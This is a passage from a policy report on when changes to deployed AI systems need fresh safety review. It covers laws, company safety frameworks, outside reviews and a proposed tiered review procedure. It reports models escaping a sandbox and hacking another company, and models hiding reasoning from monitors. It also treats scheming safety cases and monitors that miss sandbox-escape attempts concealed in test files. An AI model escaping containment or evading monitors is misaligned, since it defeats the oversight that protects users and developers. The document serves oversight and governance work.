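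A developer can also modify and run a model many times inside the company without publishing a transparency report, because the duty to publish one begins with deployment. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The next month, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

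The Governor of California has since recommended stronger rules in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing after deployment could become a form of change control if the standards specified which updates needed a new test. For now, these are recommendations and SB 53 has not changed.

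New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, although large developers have been able to register since November 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and requires developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the law. The incident reports could reveal that an update had caused serious problems, but only after the harm had occurred.

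### The federal government

Federal practice is harder to describe because little of it is in published rules. The government has not made clear whether the voluntary access in the June 2026 executive order extends to an improved version of a model already on sale. It seems to consider more than entirely new model families, since the early limits on GPT-5.6 Sol applied to a later version in OpenAI's GPT-5 line. That case does not show how officials would treat a monthly update that kept the same name.

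The Commerce Department's action that June, which forced two Anthropic models off the market for a time, did not depend on an update. This power resembles a product recall more than change control, because the government can act against a model already in use whether or not the developer has altered it. A recall power is useful when a review has missed something, but it does not establish which changes a developer should submit for review.

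Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan's bill, that would set a federal minimum for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that build their own successors.

### Computing power as a trigger

A developer can calculate training compute, before or after training, from the number of chips, their speed and their running time. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that a model will cross it. A capability test cannot give the same early warning because it requires the finished model.

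A Commission spokesperson described the 10^23 criterion as fairly straightforward for companies to assess, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. It is harder for outsiders to assess. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, so it was unsure about more than a third of its candidates. A regulator that can demand records would be able to assess models more reliably than outsiders can.

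A computing threshold is also easier for small companies to apply. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own letters can immediately tell that it is far below the one-third threshold. A test based on capability or risk would require the clinic to run evaluations that it probably lacks the staff to interpret.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations looked less secure after Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on December 4, 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 and RAISE do not treat such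 models as frontier models, so whether an update to one of them is "substantial" never arises under either law.

The most powerful Claude models may still be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, argues that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more than 10^26 operations. This is an outsider's estimate, but Kaplan's word "most" allows for it. If Nesov is right, the laws would cover the strongest models and miss some slightly weaker ones that far more businesses may be using.

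Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. He said this was about one-hundredth of the computing used for leading models and warned that the compliance costs would fall on smaller developers and help their richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's figures suggest that the gap is much smaller for many capable models, but Sacks is right that a lower threshold would cover more companies.

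Any fixed computing threshold will also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 could be reproduced with about 10^25 by 2027. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold for systemic risk when necessary. California will probably move more slowly. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but lawmakers replaced this power with an annual report of recommendations to the Legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

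Anthropic's models show how much later training can add to a model's capabilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. These scores do not measure how much computing the later training used, so they are stronger evidence against a threshold based on pretraining computing alone than against one based on total computing.

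Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. A threshold based on total training compute avoids that loophole because it counts both stages. It still doesn't count a new scaffold, a browser or a larger run-time budget, so a developer trying to stay below it would have a reason to rely on them more.

An even stronger objection to the one-third rule is that it would have missed the fine-tunes that weakened refusals or produced emergent misalignment, which used only a tiny share of the original models' computing. A computing threshold for deciding which models a law covers can tolerate some error, because capable models tend to need a lot of computing. There is much less reason to expect a modification's danger to rise with the computing it used.

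The Commission can reasonably reply that the rule is meant to allocate paperwork among companies, not to detect dangerous changes. It allocates the paperwork with little burden, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for checking many of the changes that customers make. A business that uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a model has no duty under the rules for general-purpose models to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The original provider could check if the business used its fine-tuning service, but if the business downloaded the weights, the provider may never learn that the modified model exists.

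## What AI developers promise to do when a model changes

European and Californian law let developers release most updates without a regulator's permission, so control of these updates depends largely on the companies' own safety frameworks. These are published policies that explain how a company will assess and respond to severe risks. The important part for change control is the trigger, the event that obliges the company to reassess a system. Early frameworks used numerical triggers, such as a given increase in computing, but current ones rely mostly on the company's own judgement that a model has become significantly more capable or more dangerous.

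### Anthropic's old and new triggers

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with how well the developer uses it:

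E = C × A,

where C is the amount of computing and A the efficiency of the training methods. A developer that doubled both would quadruple E and set off the trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which C and A each triple in a year, so E grows ninefold. At that pace, E would take between seven and eight months to quadruple, and the six-month trigger would usually come first. The six-month trigger was also the more useful one for models already on sale, because a new tool or a better prompt adds nothing to training compute.

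The interval was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened it because its teams were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. The omission matters more than the delay because extra attempts can raise a model's score a lot.

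In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped both triggers. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model and describes what the models can do, how they behave, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It also covers internal models if Anthropic decides that they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either of sabotage by the model or of AI research that runs largely without people.

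Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

The 30 days run from the company's determination, not from the model's first use. If employees started using a model on March 1 and the company made its determination on April 1, the analysis would be due on May 1. The policy does not require employees to stop using the model in the meantime.

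The two versions of Anthropic's policy differ most on when the company must delay training or deploying a model. Anthropic previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now says it cannot follow its own recommendations for the industry unilaterally, because if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones might take the lead. It still promises to delay in certain situations, for example if it has a model able to automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It may pause in other cases, but it has not promised to.

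Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks other developers already create.

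### Keeping safeguards as described

A company can also make a system more dangerous by weakening its safeguards, which neither of Anthropic's old triggers measured. Under the current policy, when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to keep its practice consistent with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

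This makes the Risk Report a baseline, much like a nuclear plant's safety analysis report, except that Anthropic can depart from it without anyone's approval. Outsiders may also learn of a departure long after it happens. Anthropic's second report, published on August 14, 2026, covered the period up to July 15. If Anthropic had loosened a filter on July 16, it could have left the change out of that report, and the next one is not due until mid-February 2027, seven months after the change.

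In one case from the August report, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months of contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* also discusses a disclosure about unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The reporting has some value, because outsiders might otherwise never have learned of either case. The missing filters were probably less dangerous because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. But a report published afterwards could not have prevented any misuse during those eleven months.

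### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to updates as well as new models. It requires an assessment when a release might plausibly reach a capability threshold and OpenAI's existing safeguards do not cover the resulting risks. Its examples include cases without a major training run, such as a small update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a significant new feature that makes the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applicable. A new tool could therefore trigger an assessment even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic's policy is less clear on this point.

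In May 2026, OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. Before deploying a model covered by this framework, OpenAI runs automated tests and weighs the results with other evidence, such as human experts' attempts to misuse the model. The capability tests give only a lower bound on what the model can do, so its rating can go out of date as customers find better ways to use it, even if OpenAI changes nothing. OpenAI's list of conditions that could invalidate its justification is therefore useful even for an unchanged model.

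For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's framework adopts the Code of Practice's duty to update the Model Report. Its examples of changes that call for an update include a riskier use of the model and riskier "integrations into OpenAI's systems". Giving the model a browser would be such an integration if OpenAI did it, but only a change in use if a customer did, and OpenAI would have to notice that change before it could update the report.

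Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European Code of Practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception avoids work on a report that will soon matter less, but the older model may stay on sale after its successor appears, and the successor may be late.

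OpenAI says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments, for example when it releases an updated model. This wording does not commit OpenAI to running them.

### The pause over Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pause development at that point, and that the pause was the company's first in any part of its AI development over safety.

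OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown: the early evidence about Astra, and the July hack of Hugging Face, which involved other models. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

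Meanwhile, OpenAI said on August 18 that it would "evolve" the framework itself to cover training as well as deployment, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI had good reason to rewrite it, since the models that hacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. OpenAI also said it had judged Astra under the existing framework. Even so, the same company decided that the model had crossed the threshold, judged which safeguards would be enough, and determined when training could resume and what the next version of the rules should contain.

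The August announcement also has the most definite rule about tools in either company's documents. OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After August 7, it extended this to every use of Astra with tools in its research.

Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, employees have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the activity being watched.

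This rule is easy to apply because an engineer only needs to know which model is running and whether it has tools. Nobody has to predict whether a particular tool will "materially" increase the risk.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind also began with numerical intervals. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By the third version, in September 2025, it had moved to a more flexible rule. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

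If a Google DeepMind model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. This rule is clearer about successive versions than Anthropic's, but Google DeepMind still decides which new capabilities are meaningful.

### Fixed and flexible triggers

Developers had good reasons to move away from fixed numbers. A fourfold compute threshold would miss many of the changes that matter, including the fine-tunes that weakened refusals. Tests also go out of date, and Anthropic says its most accurate ones changed so often that it had become impractical for the board to approve them in advance. The first version of Anthropic's policy also required a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic dropped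 the sixfold requirement because its techniques could not predict capabilities that precisely.

A fixed trigger lets people see whether a company has kept its promise. Anthropic's old policy set a deadline, so the company could report that it was three days late. Under the new policy, nobody could show in the same way that it was late to recognise a model as "significantly more capable". The people who decide this may be sincere, but they work for a company that loses money when a release is delayed.

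It can be hard to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was a sensible response, because deciding whether a model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 still requires judgement but is much easier.

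Anthropic has since revised the threshold several times. A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the speed of overall AI progress. In the policy's example of ninefold growth a year, doubling the speed would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. In July, Anthropic specified that the second condition is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. It argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which steady progress does not show. The argument is reasonable, but it is awkward for a company to redefine a limit that its own models may be approaching.

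In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. She points out that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or disprove. If she is right, more auditing will achieve little until companies commit to something an auditor can check.

Setting a maximum interval between reassessments, and using judgement only to reassess sooner, would keep much of the benefit of both fixed schedules and case-by-case judgement. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly do this, because they must cover every public model at least every six months, even if the company thinks it is harmless. But six months is a long time for a model that gets new tools every few weeks.

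### What outside reviewers found

The best evidence on how far to trust these judgements is a review published in October 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It covers the part of Anthropic's August report about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers had little evidence besides Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

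The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

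These findings are more troubling for later changes than for the models METR reviewed. If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, every update that makes it more capable weakens that reason. A flexible trigger for reassessment works only if the company notices when the risk has risen, and the reviewers doubted that it would. Anthropic could follow its policy exactly and still not start a reassessment that it needed.

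Anthropic's argument has a similar structural weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. The FDA reasons similarly when it lets old clinical data support a modified heart implant. The inference is fair for a small change, but one limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly as models grow.

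METR has reached similar conclusions about the risk from automated research. It found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. Anthropic had judged the model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In November, after receiving much more confidential information, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

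Giving reviewers more access does not necessarily let the public check their conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been removed by Anthropic. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's, though METR has less reason to want a favourable answer.

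Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's officers or oversight bodies decide whether both conditions apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may have acted on the report's conclusions before they respond. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the review finished before the board sees the report.

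### One new tool under each framework

Suppose a developer assesses and releases a model, and two months later gives it a browser and the ability to run code without changing its weights. With the new tools, the model solves 25% of a set of hacking tasks, up from 10%. The flexible frameworks would require a reassessment only if the company considered that increase significant, and it would know about the increase only if it had already run the test. The table gives the most natural reading of each framework.

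| Framework | Does the change start a reassessment? | Who decides? | What does the company publish? | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Probably not yet: training compute is unchanged, and only two months of improvements have accumulated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An overview after the next full assessment | Only if an assessment finds that the model needs stronger safeguards |
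| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Only if Anthropic treats the model with its new tools as a "significantly more capable" model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A separate analysis if so; otherwise, any discussion comes in the next Risk Report | No general duty to wait, but a separate analysis would accompany the release |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Yes, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Possibly a system card, which describes the tests and safeguards | Yes, if the model crosses a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover |
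| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Yes, if the tools materially undermine the case for accepting the risk; lighter tests are optional | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An updated Model Report for the EU's AI Office, and possibly a system card | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable; in the EU, also until any required update to the report is complete |
| Google DeepMind, third version (2025) | Yes, if the company counts this as a new version with meaningful new capabilities | An internal governance body | Possibly a model card, which summarises the tests | Yes, if the model reaches a critical capability level, until the safety case is approved |

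## Deciding whether a change to an AI system needs new review

Company frameworks mostly require engineers to reassess a model when something has changed "significantly" or "materially". The nuclear rule is more specific, and much of it can be applied to AI. The procedure below adapts it in five steps: record the baseline, screen each change, answer a fixed set of questions about the changes that remain, assign a tier of review, and have someone independent check the result. Most of the first step and parts of the others come from published proposals for maintaining safety cases. The exact questions, the four tiers and the worked example were devised for this report and have not been tested.

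Reviewing every change in full would make this sorting unnecessary, but it would be very expensive for a frontier system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) comes close to this approach. Its framework requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it goes back into operation, which may suit a machine that gets two updates a year. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), one round of review of one safety case took about four person-months. At that rate, a developer that made a hundred changes a month would need 400 full-time reviewers.

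### Recording the baseline

Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell exactly which system the safety case covered, because "the model" might have meant the language model alone or the model with its scaffold, memory and tools. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

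They therefore drew up their own description, with 11 components. Two are human roles: the person who sets the task and the person who reviews the work and can stop it. The others are the scaffold, the prompt, the memory, the language model, the access controls, the gateway to the tools, the monitors, the logs and the process for handling incidents. Google DeepMind's tests had covered only the language model.

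A baseline record should identify every part precisely enough for an engineer to notice any change, and state the limits within which the developer tested it. Suppose a developer hosts a coding agent for business customers. The agent edits a copy of the customer's code and runs tests in a sandbox, and a person then decides whether to accept the work. Its record might look like this:

| Part | What the record identifies | Tested limit |
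|---|---|---|
| Weights | A digital fingerprint of the weights file and any adapter | No further training |
| System prompt | The full text and version number | This text only |
| Scaffold and serving software | The version of each program | One agent, with no helpers |
| Tools and permissions | A file editor and a test runner | No internet, spending or access to live systems |
| Run-time computing | Model settings | 2 million tokens and one attempt per job |
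| Memory | None kept | Every job starts empty |
| Safeguards | The monitor's version and alarm threshold, and the staff who respond | The monitor checks each action before it runs |
| Users | The rules for vetting customers | Vetted businesses |
| Tests | The tasks, the scaffold, the grading method and the result of every task | Results expire after six months |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. But a business that rents its model from another company cannot fingerprint the model's weights. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary firm, RobotCorp, that builds on a Gemini agent. RobotCorp assures its own configured version of the agent and lists the supplied agent among the things its safety case relies on but does not assure.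 Such a firm could record the supplier's version name and rerun a small fixed set of tests every day to detect unannounced updates.

The record should also state the assumptions behind the safety case, because they determine which changes matter. Lee and colleagues distinguish arguments that a system is incapable of serious harm from arguments that it is capable of serious harm but under control. Their example of a control argument assumes that nobody will steal the weights or modify the system so that it can use its dangerous abilities. Making a model more capable could undermine an inability argument even if every safeguard stayed the same, while replacing a monitor would matter only to an argument that relied on control.

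Developers already write down some of these assumptions. In Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that some kinds of catastrophic harm are likely to be mitigated. An engineer who changed the company's internal monitoring could check the claim about mitigation first. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) similarly proposes that developers of autonomous systems tag the parts of the safety argument that still lack evidence or depend on monitoring, so that engineers can start from those tags when something changes.

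The coding agent's safety case might rest on five assumptions:

- The agent could not carry out a serious cyberattack within its token budget, even if it tried.
- It refuses nearly all openly harmful requests.
- The monitor catches at least 95% of attempts to leave the sandbox.
- Nothing the agent does affects the outside world until a person accepts its work.
- Every job starts in the state that the developer tested.

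Each assumption needs a result that would disprove it. For example, the first might be disproved if the agent solved more than 5 of 100 hacking tasks. Google DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but Barrett and colleagues objected that the company had not tied this period to measurable criteria. They were especially concerned because the company would spend those months adding abilities that could invalidate the case. An agent that understands its own situation, for instance, is more useful to customers but also better able to scheme.

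### Screening a change

In screening, an engineer checks whether a change could affect any recorded limit or assumption. Reactor engineers can often tell by tracing which parts depend on which. Nobody can trace a fine-tune's effect on refusals this way, so AI screening should rely less on prediction. Any change to the weights, tools, permissions, token budget, memory, safeguards or user group should go straight to the full questions. An engineer may screen out other changes if they affect no assumption and a standard set of automated tests shows no unexpected results.

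Some changes come from outside the company. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, warns that a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure". It lists cloud services, new users and newly discovered hazards as causes, along with fine-tuning. If someone publishes a way around the coding agent's refusals, the assumption about refusals may be false the same day, even though the developer changed nothing. The developer should screen such events just as it screens its own updates.

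### The adapted questions

If a change fails the screening, the developer answers six questions adapted from the eight nuclear criteria. None of the questions is about how much code or computing the change involves.

| Question | Example of a change that gives a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is a harm in the safety case more likely? | The agent refuses fewer requests for malicious code |
| Would such a harm be worse or harder to reverse? | The agent edits live systems instead of copies |
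| Is a new kind of harm possible? | An agent that only wrote code can now spend money |
| Is a safeguard weaker, or could it fail unnoticed? | The monitor skips some actions when it is overloaded |
| Does the system go beyond a tested limit? | Customers can run ten agents together |
| Has the test method changed or lost its validity? | The new model recognises the test more often |

If the developer cannot answer a question, it should treat the answer as yes. As under the nuclear rule, an improvement in one respect cannot offset a decline in another. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise warns against releasing an update just because it raises the average benchmark score.

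The last question is broader than the nuclear criterion behind it, which concerns changes to a company's method of analysis. An AI developer's test or monitor can stop working because the model has changed, even if the test or monitor has not. Developers commonly use one language model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing down their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier solved problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. An unchanged monitor that relies on written reasoning would have less information about how such a model reached its answers.

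The same study found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A developer that installs a new model should therefore retest its old monitors.

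### Choosing a tier of review

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests running targeted regression tests after minor changes and re-evaluating the whole system after some major ones. Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check whether anything has become worse. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes rechecking low-impact claims automatically and leaving high-stakes ones to people. The tiers below combine these ideas.

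| Tier | When it applies | What the developer does before release |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Screening finds no possible effect | Logs the change and the standard test results |
| Targeted tests | Screening finds a possible effect, but tests can show that every answer is no | Runs the old and new versions side by side on the relevant tests |
| Partial review | An answer is yes or unclear, but most of the safety case still stands | Rewrites the affected part, which people outside the team must approve |
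| Full review | A new kind of severe harm is possible, or an assumption behind most of the safety case has failed | Sets a new baseline, writes a new safety case and obtains an outside review |

A very small change can need a full review if it reaches an important system. Barrett and colleagues cite two routine software updates that went wrong. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The updates did this much damage without a clever attacker because they had access to privileged systems and ordinary controls failed to stop them.

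### Checking the classification

The team that built a change wants to release it, so someone else should check the team's choice of tier. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers assess the risks themselves before reading the developer's assessment, so that it does not bias them. The same method would work here on a smaller scale. The checker would receive a description of the change and the baseline record, choose a tier, and only then see the team's choice. If the two disagreed, the higher tier would apply until they resolved the difference.

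The checker should also sample the changes that the team screened out, since nobody else will look at them again. If 2% of those changes deserved a review, a random sample of 50 would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance. These figures assume that the checker recognises any mistake in the sample. At San Onofre, an inspector looked at Edison's evaluation and found nothing wrong, so checkers need enough time and expertise to challenge the engineers' reasoning.

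For most changes, the checker could be an employee who does not report to the product team. Outside review is slower, and four person-months of work would delay any release, so it makes sense to reserve it for the highest tier. Developers could shorten the wait by giving reviewers the risk analysis and system description at the start, since Barrett and colleagues spent part of their time reconstructing both.

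### Six changes to a coding agent

The table shows the most likely tier for each of six changes that the developer of the coding agent might want to make. Test results could move several of them to a higher or lower tier.

| Change | Main concern | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an outdated command in the system prompt | None found in screening | Record |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of good code repairs | Refusals may weaken | Targeted tests |
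| Adding a payment tool | A new kind of harm, outside the sandbox | Full review |
| Raising the token budget tenfold | The agent may become capable of a serious attack | Targeted tests, or full review if it does |
| Adding memory that lasts between jobs | The old tests started with an empty memory | Partial review |
| Replacing the monitor with a cheaper one | The new monitor may miss different attempts | Partial review |

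**The prompt correction.** The old prompt told the agent to run tests with a command that no longer exists. The new wording affects no permission or safeguard, and the standard tests give the same results as before. An equally short edit could need much more review if it deleted a sentence telling the agent to stay inside the sandbox, because that would weaken a safeguard. The Siren results showed how much such instructions can matter.

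The fine-tuning examples are harmless, but harmless fine-tuning has weakened refusals in experiments, so the developer sends both versions the same 1,000 harmful requests. If the old version answers 20 of them unsafely and the new one 22, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the developer can move on to its other tests. If the new version gives 60 unsafe answers, the change needs at least a partial review. The developer should also check the 5,000 repairs for insecure code, because training on it can cause misbehaviour on tasks unrelated to programming.

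The new payment tool lets the agent spend up to $500 per job on software licences and cloud services. The agent's mistakes could lose customers money, a harm that the old safety case did not consider. The agent could also rent a computer outside the sandbox, where the monitor does not cover it and the token budget does not apply. The tool therefore undermines several of the old safety case's assumptions. The developer could redesign the change so that a person must approve every purchase and the tool can pay only for licences on a fixed list. A partial review might then be enough, because nothing would leave the sandbox without a person's approval.

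The developer tested the agent with 2 million tokens per job, but customers will now get 20 million. The developer needs to repeat the hacking tests with 20 million tokens, because the old results are weak evidence of what the agent can do with the higher limit. If the agent still fails nearly all the tests, the developer can keep assuming that it is incapable of hacking, now up to 20 million tokens. If it starts to succeed, the developer can no longer use that inability to argue that the agent is safe, and needs either a full review or a different argument that relies on controls.

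Suppose a developer adds persistent memory to an approved agent so that it can keep notes about each customer's code. The existing test results all came from jobs with an empty memory, so they no longer describe what customers use. The developer needs tests that run over hundreds of successive jobs, including some in which an attacker plants a misleading note. Barrett and colleagues add that an agent can use its memory to build up knowledge of its surroundings across sessions, even if no single session reveals much. If the notes could pass from one customer to another, a leak would be a new kind of harm and the change would need a full review.

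To compare the new monitor with the old one, the developer can run both on the same recorded actions, including 400 planted attempts to leave the sandbox. Suppose each monitor misses 12 attempts and catches 97%, but the new monitor misses every attempt in which the agent hid a command inside a test file. An attacker or a misaligned agent could exploit that gap repeatedly. The developer should therefore compare the individual misses as well as the totals, and the people who approve the change should see both.

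### Effects that combine

The developer might want to release all six changes together. Nuclear engineers normally evaluate each change separately unless the changes depend on one another, but in an AI system any two changes may interact, even if nobody intended them to. Six changes can form 57 combinations of two or more, which is too many to test thoroughly.

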